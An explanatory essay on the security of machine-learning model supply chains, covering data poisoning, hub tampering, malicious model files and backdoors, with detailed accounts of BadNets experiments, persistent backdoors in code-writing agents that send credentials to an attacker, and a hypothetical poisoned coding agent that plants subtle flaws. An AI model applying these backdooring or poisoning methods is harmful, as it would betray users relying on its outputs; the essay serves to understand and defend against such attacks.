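# Centralised and decentralised deep learning: the security argument about model supply chains

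## What centralised means and how a model reaches its users

In deep learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine what it does with any input. Finding good weights takes so much data and computing power that most organisations use a model somebody else trained. The trainer, or anyone able to interfere with the training, can hide behaviour in the model that its users may never notice. The security argument about who should train the models that everyone else depends on starts from this risk.

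Radiologists at Emory University in Atlanta, for example, wanted to turn written reports of head scans into labels that state whether a bleed inside the skull is fresh or old. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adapted Google DeepMind's Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. They trained it further on 2,000 real reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled. On 100 test reports the adapted model scored 0.845 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.850 for GPT-4o. Building it cost about six dollars in labelling fees and computing time. By their estimate it fits on one consumer graphics card, so a hospital can run it without sending patients' reports elsewhere. The project was a study, not a live service, but it included nearly every stage at which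 someone else can affect a model.

### From raw data to a hospital's server

Gemma's history starts with data collection. Companies that train large language models gather text from all over the internet, and outsiders can tamper with some of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks that the US standards agency NIST publishes, describes how an attacker could exploit datasets published as lists of web addresses instead of the content itself. The attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new material there, which the next trainer to download from the list will collect. Insiders can tamper with data more easily. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, imagines a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. Both are cases of data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training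 data to change what the model learns.

The model then learns general patterns from that material in a stage called pre-training. The trainer controls the mix of data, the code and the finished weights at this stage, as does any employee with enough access or any intruder who gets into the company's systems. The trainer also relies on code written by others. TensorFlow, a Google library for building such models, had 2.5 million lines of code when Lohn wrote, and thousands of people around the world contribute to such tools.

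Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, and a model often goes through it more than once. The original trainer may fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Emory's team then fine-tuned the model to read scan reports, using labels supplied by GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore influenced a model that it neither built nor ran, and Mansuri and colleagues note that their model inherits GPT-4o's mistakes. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, count this sort of labelling among four ways of reusing a pre-trained model. An account of where a model came from can easily omit it.

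Models often reach users through a model hub, a site from which people download models by many publishers. Jiang and colleagues sorted eight hubs into open hubs, where anyone can upload, gated hubs, which restrict contributions, and commercial hubs, which accept only their owner's. Hugging Face, by far the largest of the eight, is open. It held about 61,000 models at their count, and more than two million by the time Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied its download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A malicious publisher can upload a doctored model there. Someone who steals a publisher's password, or an insider at the hub, could replace a good file with a bad one.

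Large models often reach users in compressed form. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits into less memory. Emory's team quantised Gemma themselves, loading it at four bits per weight with a software package called Unsloth. Many other users download a copy that a third party has already compressed. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in such repackaging (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) account for more than 22% of recent downloads. Whoever makes the compressed copy has the entire model and could change it before passing it on.

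The last stage is hosting, where users either run the model themselves or send each question to a company's servers. University Hospital Bonn chose to run models itself. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß et al., 2026) reports a one-week pilot there in which 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on one server with eight graphics cards. The system has since become a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. When a company hosts the model, the user never holds the weights, and the host can change the model from one release to the next. Mansuri and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping a fixed copy in-house.

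The model supply chain is the data, code, base models, trainers, hubs and hosts through which a model reaches its user. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a network of computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications. Because these components depend on one another, a flaw in one can pass to everything downstream. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, from what data and earlier models, and by what steps. The part that names the earlier models is its lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and some of these trees are many generations deep. Provenance records are often incomplete. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose makers disclose available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

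### Four questions in one word

"Centralised" can answer four different questions about such a chain, and the answers need not agree.

In one sense, training is centralised when one party trains a model and many others rely on it. Vassilev and colleagues describe organisations building a wide range of applications on a fairly small number of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other parties have trained on very large datasets.

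Researchers who work with medical records often use "centralised" to describe data held in one place instead. *Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (2026), a study of breast cancer data from several institutions, uses "centralized learning" to mean pooling all the records before training. It compares this with local learning, in which each institution trains its own model, and federated learning, in which the institutions keep their records in-house and exchange updates to a shared model.

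Centralisation can also be measured by the number of sites that distribute models. Open-weight models are highly centralised by this measure, since Hugging Face is the main place where people share them. The publishers on Hugging Face are much less concentrated. Longpre and colleagues report that in 2025 companies' models accounted for 37% of downloads and those of unaffiliated individuals for 39%. Many of the smaller publishers, however, adapt base models trained by others.

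The remaining question is who holds and runs the weights. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters on a single machine inside its closed network. The hospital controls how the model runs, but it got the weights from an outside trainer.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Where the training data sits | How the weights spread | Who runs them |
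|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital downloads an open-weight model | One company | With that company | Mostly through one hub | Each user |
| A hospital queries a company's servers | One company | With that company | They stay with the host | The host |
| Several hospitals use federated learning | All of them, jointly | At each hospital | Among the participants | Each participant |
| Each hospital trains its own model | Each one separately | At each hospital | They stay at home | Each hospital |

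Federated learning is the case most likely to mislead, because people call it decentralised for keeping the data apart, yet it produces one shared model on which every participant relies. Specialists also use the two words to distinguish kinds of federated learning. In *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), the centralised kind has a server that combines everyone's updates, while in the decentralised kind the participants exchange updates directly with one another. Participants in the centralised kind must trust the server, because whoever controls it can corrupt the shared model.

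The security argument concerns how many parties train models. In this argument, deep learning is centralised when one party trains a model that many others rely on, and decentralised when many parties train, either separately or jointly on one model. Where the model runs matters less, because any hidden behaviour is in the weights and is copied with them. If a thousand hospitals each run a private copy of the same model, every copy contains whatever its trainer put there. Holding the weights does let the hospitals examine them and keep them from changing, and a hub that nearly everyone uses is a tempting place for attackers to swap files, but neither fact changes who decided what the model learned.

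### Hidden behaviour and hidden code

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger is a small square of white pixels in a picture. The model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's answer whenever the square is there. Lohn cites an attack on a language system in which odd letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb" determined whether the system classified a review as positive or negative.

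A backdoor in the base model that Emory used could have made the model label any report containing some rare phrase "no fresh bleed". Nothing suggests that anyone put one there. But the 100 test reports would almost certainly not have contained the phrase, so the score would still have been 0.845. Emory's own fine-tuning might not have removed the backdoor either, since researchers have found backdoors that persist after a user trains the model further.

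A model file can also contain malicious code. Pickle, a common format for saving objects in the programming language Python, can run instructions when a program opens the file, so loading a downloaded model may give an attacker control of the computer. *DITTO* (2026) reports Pickle files in 929 of 10,023 recent and popular Hugging Face repositories, or 9.3%. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the suspect files and labelled 21 as unsafe and 2,998 as calling for caution. Safetensors, one of the safer formats, stores the weights without any instructions to run. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that this format does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself.

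The defences differ as much as the attacks do. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built a tool that monitors what a model file does to the host computer while it loads, answers or trains. It flags behaviour a model should not need, such as starting an unexpected program. They tested it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face and on sets of known attacks, and observed no missed attacks or false alarms. Their definition of an attack excludes poisoning, which this method cannot detect because a backdoored model that mislabels a scan performs the same kinds of operations on the computer as any other model.

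Malware can be hidden in pieces among a model's weights, where antivirus software may not scan, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries. The harm still comes from code that something must reassemble and run, and the model's answers can stay normal.

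### Integrity and confidentiality

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping something secret, from integrity, which means keeping it unaltered. For an AI system, confidentiality covers the weights, the training data, and the user's questions and the model's answers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour. A thief who copies a company's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model's behaviour, while someone who plants a backdoor breaches integrity even if nothing leaks.

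The "or" in that definition matters because either an intruder or the trainer can plant a backdoor. An intruder's change is unauthorised, while a trainer has full authority over the model, so the trainer's change meets the definition only because it is secret from the people who use the model. The argument about centralised training has to cover both cases.

Confidentiality is a large part of why hospitals run their own models. Bonn's system blocks outward connections and shuts components down if a forbidden outside route opens, and its monitors detected no outside connection during the pilot. This is good evidence that patient data stayed within the system, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek-R1 learned in training, although the isolation would make it hard for a backdoor to send records anywhere. Nowak and colleagues themselves warn that local hosting does not rule out leaks through a compromised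 supply chain. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering with learned behaviour is also harder to spot than tampering with a program, because a poisoned example leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

People who accept that a trainer can hide behaviour in a model still disagree about what to do. Some would avoid depending on a few suppliers, because one compromised model then reaches everyone. Others would rely on a few developers who can afford to guard their training well, and others would spread the training among many parties so that no single one controls the result. Much of the disagreement is about matters of fact: how much of the training data an attacker must control, whether a user can find or remove a backdoor, and what a provenance record proves. The answers determine what governments and buyers should require of suppliers.

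## The risk of letting someone else train the model

Emory's 100 test reports would almost certainly have missed a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, and any test on ordinary data has the same weakness. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made this argument for deep learning in *BadNets* and supported it with working attacks on image classifiers. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues lists theirs as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Their networks were tiny by present standards, and both attacks and defences have developed since.

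In 2017, training a good image network could take weeks on many processors, so many organisations paid a cloud company to do it. Two days before that year's submission deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the price of a machine with 16 graphics processors on Amazon's cloud reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. Researchers had studied poisoned training data since 2006, but typically assumed the attacker could influence only part of the data. Someone who outsources training hands over the whole process, so Gu and colleagues let their attacker control all of it.

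### What the user checks

They described two situations. In outsourced training, the user sends the trainer a dataset and the design of the network (the number of layers, their sizes and so on), and the trainer sends back the weights. The trainer may add examples to the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or even write the weights by hand, but can't change the design, because the user would notice. The attacker therefore can't use the easy method of attaching a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Instead, the attacker has to find weights that make a network designed only for the user's task also respond to the trigger.

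In the other situation, the user downloads a pre-trained model from a public collection and adapts it to a related task, a practice called transfer learning. The attacker controls only the early part of the training, so the backdoor has to survive the user's adaptation, which uses data the attacker has never seen.

In both cases the user doesn't fully trust the trainer and runs an acceptance test. Write $A(F_\Theta, D)$ for the share of examples in a dataset $D$ that a network $F$ with weights $\Theta$ labels correctly. The user keeps back a validation set, $D_{valid}$, which the trainer never sees, and accepts the weights $\Theta'$ only if

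$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

The threshold $a^*$ might come from the user's knowledge of the task, the score of a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract with the trainer.

The attacker chooses a secret property of inputs, such as a sticker on a road sign. Let $P(x) = 1$ if an input $x$ has this property and $P(x) = 0$ if it does not. The attacker then looks for weights $\Theta_{adv}$ that meet two conditions:

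$$A(F_{\Theta_{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

$$F_{\Theta_{adv}}(x) \ne F_{\Theta_{honest}}(x) \quad \text{whenever } P(x) = 1$$

Here $F(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and $\Theta_{honest}$ stands for the weights an honest trainer would have returned. An attack is targeted if the attacker also chooses the wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label is enough.

Measuring accuracy on a validation set cannot reveal the backdoor, because the set consists of ordinary inputs and the backdoor acts only on inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose the backdoored and honest networks agree on every input without the trigger, and a fraction $q$ of the validation set contains the trigger. Their scores then differ by at most $q$. If the user collected the validation set without knowing the trigger, $q$ will almost always be zero and the scores will be identical. Ten times as much data of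 the same kind would make no difference. Held-out accuracy is a good estimate of how often a model fails on inputs that occur by chance, but not of how often it fails on inputs that an attacker chooses.

A suspicious user could try to guess the trigger. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a user who knew that the trigger was a single bright pixel would have only 784 positions to check. Four bright pixels could be arranged in about 15.6 billion ways, and the trigger might not be a pattern of bright pixels at all.

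In practice, a backdoored network won't exactly match an honestly trained one on clean inputs, since learning the trigger may affect what else the network learns. *BadNets* tested whether an attacker could keep that effect small.

### Digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which an honestly trained network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the bright pixel and a false label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another.

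On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and some were slightly lower. On triggered images, even the least successful of these attacks, which turned a 1 into a 5, produced the attacker's chosen label 99.91% of the time. Another version, designed to make the network read each triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 7 as an 8, caused it to mislabel more than 99% of triggered images.

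The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. A trainer who controls the whole process can easily add that many, but an outsider would struggle to. Later attacks have worked with far fewer.

A backdoor in a digit classifier poses little danger, so the researchers next tested a detector that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They trained it on a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoor was meant to make the detector classify a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

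| Detector | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the clean averages comparable and conclude that all three detectors would pass validation. This seems right for the yellow square and the flower. The bomb detector lost 2.9 points, so a user with a threshold of 89% would have rejected it. All three also got worse at reading clean speed-limit signs, the bomb detector by 12 points. A user who compared results for each type of sign with those of an honest detector would have noticed a problem, but not its connection to stickers. However, people who outsource training usually have no honest detector for comparison.

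They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They had added the trigger to the other test images digitally, without adjusting for the angle of the sign, so the photograph is useful evidence that the attack can work in the street. However, it is only one photograph, and they didn't test the detector in a car.

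Another attack gave any marked sign a random wrong label. The backdoored detector scored 86.4% on clean signs but 1.3% on signs with a yellow square. The detector trained without the backdoor scored 82.0% on marked signs, eight points below its clean score, because a sticker makes a sign somewhat harder for any network to classify. The backdoor's effect is therefore the drop from 82.0% to 1.3%.

### When the user retrains the model

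To test the downloaded-model case, Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored detector on US signs, as an attacker would, and then adapted it as a user would to Swedish signs, which come in five types instead of three. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features such as shapes, and trained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. This was a common way to reuse an image network at the time. For comparison, they did the same with a US detector that had no backdoor.

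Part of the backdoor survived, and the researchers then tried to strengthen it. They had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. The user keeps this layer, so an attacker can multiply the weights feeding those neurons by some factor before publishing the model.

| Swedish network | Clean signs | Marked signs |
|---|---|---|
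| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, not strengthened | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Strengthened by a factor of 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Strengthened by a factor of 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Strengthened by a factor of 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the backdoored network was 2.2 points more accurate than the honest one on clean signs, so it would easily pass the acceptance test. Its accuracy fell 13.3 points, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on marked ones, but that was only 8.6 points below the honest network's accuracy on the same marked signs.

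The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present. This figure comes from the network strengthened by a factor of 20, and it fits a comparison on marked signs, where the honest network scored 70.2% and this one 45.1%, a gap of 25.1 points. The same network's score fell by 23.2 points from clean to marked signs. In a shorter workshop version, Gu and colleagues report only the factor of 10, and measure a drop of 23.7 points from the honest network's score on clean signs. All of these comparisons show a real effect, but they use different baselines.

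Strengthening also makes the backdoor easier to notice. Gu and colleagues report that strengthening by a factor of 20 reduced clean accuracy by 3%, but the network scored 4.4 points below the honestly trained one. A user who expected about 73% might well reject a model that scored 68%. The unstrengthened version would pass the user's check, but it does less harm, and the attacker did not choose which wrong answer the network would give in either version.

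Further training can weaken a backdoor, so researchers have designed attacks to withstand it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called ordinary backdoors "highly constrained" by transfer learning and designed a stronger kind, the latent backdoor, to overcome this. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative attacks on language models lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, and presents an attack designed to persist.

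Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested the downloaded-model threat on models that write and run code. When the model reads a file containing a short trigger comment, it issues a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, was 100% at first. Fine-tuning the models on clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer would, reduced the rate to 20% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% for one with 30 billion. Further training that rewarded the models for solving programming tasks barely changed these rates. When the researchers prepared the smaller model in advance to withstand both rounds of training, the rate was still 76% at the end.

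These numbers are worrying for anyone who hopes fine-tuning will clean a model, but the 30-billion-parameter model would probably have failed an acceptance test. It solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that anyone who knew the original score would have noticed. The smaller model showed no such drop, since it solved none of the problems before the backdoor was inserted and 4.3% afterwards.

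*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of language models pre-trained on data containing poisoned examples, gives *BadNets* firmer modern support. At every model size, the average benchmark score of the poisoned models was within one point of the clean model's. With 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so no sensible score threshold would separate them.

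### The Caffe Model Zoo

A backdoored model does no harm until somebody uses it, so Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. They studied the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks. It was a wiki page listing 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Each model typically had an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to the weights, usually stored elsewhere. The entry was also supposed to give a hash, a short string computed from the weights file. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches.

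They found 22 entries with no hash. A popular model called Network in Network had a hash that didn't match the file. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. They suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker replacing the file would have caused the same mismatch.

The simplest attack was to edit the wiki, either to add a backdoored model or to redirect an existing link. An attacker could also break into the server that stored the weights, or replace the file during download if the connection was unencrypted. Other software, including Google's TensorFlow and Apple's CoreML, could convert Caffe models to its own format, so a backdoored model could spread beyond Caffe users.

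Gu, Liu and colleagues repeated the survey in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* and found little improvement. The collection had grown to 44 models, and 20 of the 27 entries on GitHub lacked a hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 entries. They also examined Keras, another popular software library, which listed a hash for every model. When they replaced one hash with a row of zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway because a bug had disabled the check. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

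The surveys show how easily someone could have swapped a model, but they are not evidence that anyone did. Gu and colleagues recommended that users get pre-trained models from trusted sources, over channels that protect files in transit, and that collections require digital signatures. Software distributors already knew how to do this. Gu and colleagues also called for ways to outsource training that guarantee its integrity, and for ways to detect backdoors. One idea was to look for parts of a network that never become active during validation and examine what they do.

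Hashes and signatures protect against someone who replaces an honest trainer's file. Hugging Face has since introduced model signing, though *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes adoption as limited. But a dishonest trainer can also validly sign a backdoored model. That leaves only the advice to choose a trustworthy provider, and *BadNets* doesn't explain how to identify one.

### How far the argument goes

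The argument that a trainer can hide behaviour from an acceptance test is strong. If anything, the attacker in *BadNets* had a harder task than a trainer has today, because the user supplied the network's design. People who download a large language model accept the trainer's design along with the weights, and the NIST catalogue describes backdoors that attackers build into the design.

Validation still catches poisoning that makes a model worse overall, and sometimes narrower damage. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one chosen category 99% of the time. A validation set would probably expose this, since the failures occur on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues also found the neurons that responded to their own trigger, although they knew what to look for, so their experiments don't show that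 every kind of inspection must fail. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since proved that for a large class of networks a trainer can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

An attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the model once it is in use. This is easy if the model reads web pages or other people's code, and harder if it reads scans inside a closed hospital network. For road signs, the attacker may not need a backdoor, because other researchers had already designed stickers that could make an honestly trained network misread a stop sign. A backdoor lets the attacker use any sticker, including an inconspicuous one, but training the network in-house would not have prevented attacks with the specially designed stickers.

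*BadNets* does not show that backdoors are common. In the real poisoning cases in the NIST catalogue, outsiders rather than trainers attacked systems that kept learning from new data after release. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and other attackers fed misleading examples to Gmail's spam filter and to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware.

The more recent *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows program for remote control of a computer at the end of the model file. It later altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. The low count is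 reassuring about this sort of malware, but it is little evidence about backdoors in the weights, because both tricks used parts of the file that training doesn't touch. Such backdoors are hard to find, so the lack of known cases is also weak evidence that they are rare.

The argument doesn't show that spreading training among more parties would help, either. It involves one user and one trainer, and it applies equally to a large company and to a hobbyist. Suppose every trainer has the same chance of delivering a backdoored model. A user who picks one of ten trainers runs the same risk as a user who has only one available. The number of trainers does affect how many users a single bad model can reach. The chance may also differ between trainers, since a small one may be less well guarded but also a less attractive target. If many parties train one model jointly, each of them may be able to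 poison it, as in the collaborative attack. An organisation that trains its own model may still depend on outside data, and Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by adding examples to the training set.

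## The case against depending on a few suppliers

The main argument against depending on a few suppliers is that one bad model can affect many users at the same time. Having more trainers to choose from limits how many people a bad model can reach, though it doesn't by itself make any user safer. Security researchers first made this argument about operating systems.

### The monoculture argument

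By one estimate, Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared this to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one would work on the rest. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next), had already spread quickly because each new computer they reached was likely to be similar to the last.

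Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, such as a hospital's backup generator, protects against random breakdowns, because two generators rarely fail on the same day. A spare computer doesn't protect against a worm if it has the same flaw as the first, but a different kind of computer might, which is the benefit of diversity. They thought ordinary desktops needed diversity most, because a country can assign specialists to guard a few vital systems, such as airport flight control, but not every home and office.

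Gartenberg, a critic quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, objected that attackers go after whatever is popular, so any alternative to Windows that caught on would attract attacks too. Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. Geer partly agreed, saying that a monoculture of Linux, a free rival to Windows, would be just as bad. But the argument for diversity still holds, because if five equally popular systems have different flaws, an attack on one system reaches only a fifth of the computers.

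### Shared parts in machine learning

Lohn applied the same reasoning to machine learning in 2021. He started with Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers. When the flaw became public in April 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable.

Machine learning relies even more heavily on shared resources, and Lohn found the same weakness in its data, models and code. Developers of image recognition tended to start from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures, because building a replacement would cost too much. Pre-trained models save even more work, but can pass on their flaws. TensorFlow and most of its competitors use NumPy, a library for numerical computing, so a NumPy flaw that researchers found in 2019 affected all of them. Its severity was rated 9.8 out of 10.

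Lohn also sketched the supply chain of an imaginary language application. Its code is hosted on Microsoft's GitHub, its data comes from a Facebook service, and its pre-trained models come from Hugging Face via Amazon's servers. Hugging Face's own code depends on libraries from Google and Facebook. A company that buys from several vendors could depend on the same libraries and datasets through all of them.

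In the same year, a large group of Stanford researchers led by Rishi Bommasani introduced the term "foundation models" and warned that everything built on such a model inherits its defects.

Unlike a worm, a backdoored model doesn't spread by itself. People copy it, usually on purpose. An attacker who wants a thousand hospitals to fail on the same day has to get the trigger into all of them. A trigger that occurs everywhere, such as a date, makes this much easier.

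Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a hypothetical case in which the trigger occurs naturally. It is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies and a handful of coding agents write most of it. Chinese intelligence officers steal passwords from engineers at one AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter.

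The coding agent that the company trains on this data behaves normally until it detects signs of American software, such as the naming conventions of government contractors. It then adds subtle security flaws, at a rate low enough to look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the resulting software. When the company discovers the problem nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe, and the victims have to rewrite years of work.

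For the attack in this scenario to succeed, the poison must get past the filter, survive the rest of training and go undetected in the company's tests, and human reviewers must miss the flaws. The scenario is therefore a better guide to how bad such an attack could be than to how likely it is. Its premise about AI-written code is the least speculative part. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025.

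The scenario adds two points to the monoculture argument. First, concentration makes the attack more worthwhile as well as more damaging. Spies who plant flaws in ordinary software have to work on each program separately, whereas one subverted agent plants flaws in every program it helps to write. Second, withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the harm, because the code it had written would still be in use.

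### One supplier or ten

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users all depend on one supplier, which has a 2% chance each year of delivering a compromised model. If it does, all 100 users are affected. Now suppose that ten suppliers serve ten users each, and that each supplier's risk of compromise is independent of the others'.

Let $p$ be each supplier's yearly chance of compromise. The average number of users affected per year is $100p$, however many suppliers there are. With ten independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised is

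$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

and the chance that all of them are is $p^{10}$. Small suppliers may have weaker security, so the table also gives results for ten suppliers at 5%.

| Arrangement | Average users affected per year | Chance that anyone is affected | Chance that at least half are affected | Chance that all are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier at 2% | 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent suppliers at 2% | 2 | 18.3% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 100 million billion |
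| Ten independent suppliers at 5% | 5 | 40.1% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

If each of ten suppliers has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, switching to them from a single supplier leaves the average at two affected users a year. Compromises become about nine times as frequent, but each usually affects only ten users. A compromise that affects everyone would happen about once in 50 years with a single supplier, but almost never with ten. If each supplier's chance is 5%, a compromise of everyone is still extremely unlikely, but the average rises to five affected users a year, so the typical user is worse off than with the single supplier.

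Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of users affected. If ten hospitals lose a scan-reading system, they can send urgent cases to the other ninety, but if all hundred lose it at once, they have nowhere to send them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number affected. The single supplier then causes an average of 200 units of harm a year, ten suppliers at 2% cause 23.6, and ten suppliers at 5% cause 72.5. The ten would do less harm than the single supplier until each one's risk reached about 10%. But if harm grows in proportion to the number of users, ten suppliers at 5% cause two and a half times as much harm as one at 2%.

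Geer's 2005 *monoculture on the back of the envelope* applies the same formula to a company whose computers infect one another. With 5,000 employees, a risk of 1 in 7,200 for each is enough to give the whole company an even chance of infection. Geer's company and the ten suppliers both have many points of failure. The company does far worse because nothing contains the infection, whereas each supplier in the illustration can harm only its own ten users.

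According to Geer, an organisation can either embrace monoculture, because identical systems make it easier to manage risk consistently, or avoid it, so that some systems survive an attack. He preferred to avoid it, but noted that nobody had rushed to diversify since 2003.

### Suppliers that are not independent

The reassuring numbers in the table depend on the suppliers being independent. Suppose instead that all ten fine-tune the same base model, which has a 1% chance of compromise, and that any backdoor in it survives fine-tuning. Each supplier's total risk is still 2%, but about half of it now comes from the base model. The average is still two affected users a year, but the chance that all 100 are affected rises from 1 in 100 million billion to 1%, which is half the chance with a single supplier. Ten suppliers can therefore provide much less protection than they appear to. A shared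 dataset or distribution hub would have the same effect.

Researchers have looked for a similar effect in ordinary mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines algorithmic monoculture, in which different companies build their systems from shared components, and whether it causes the same people to be failed by every system. Suppose three employers use different hiring models, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. If the mistakes were unrelated, all three would wrongly reject only one applicant in 1,000. A much higher number would mean that the models tend to reject the same people, who then have no employer left to try. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data made systems fail the same people more often, but the results for sharing a foundation model were more complicated.

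Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which organisations are most likely to use for important work.

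This is only indirect evidence about backdoors. A backdoor that an employee plants in one company's weights won't appear in a competitor's model just because the two models make similar mistakes, but a poisoned web page that both companies collect could affect both models.

The overlap also matters to an organisation that uses two models to check each other. If each has an independent 2% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.04%, and even then the two backdoors would probably have different triggers. The organisation would notice a problem when the models disagreed. A single user can therefore benefit from diversity, though this means paying for two models and having someone settle the disagreements. The benefit largely disappears if both models descend from the same base.

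### How flaws spread on Hugging Face

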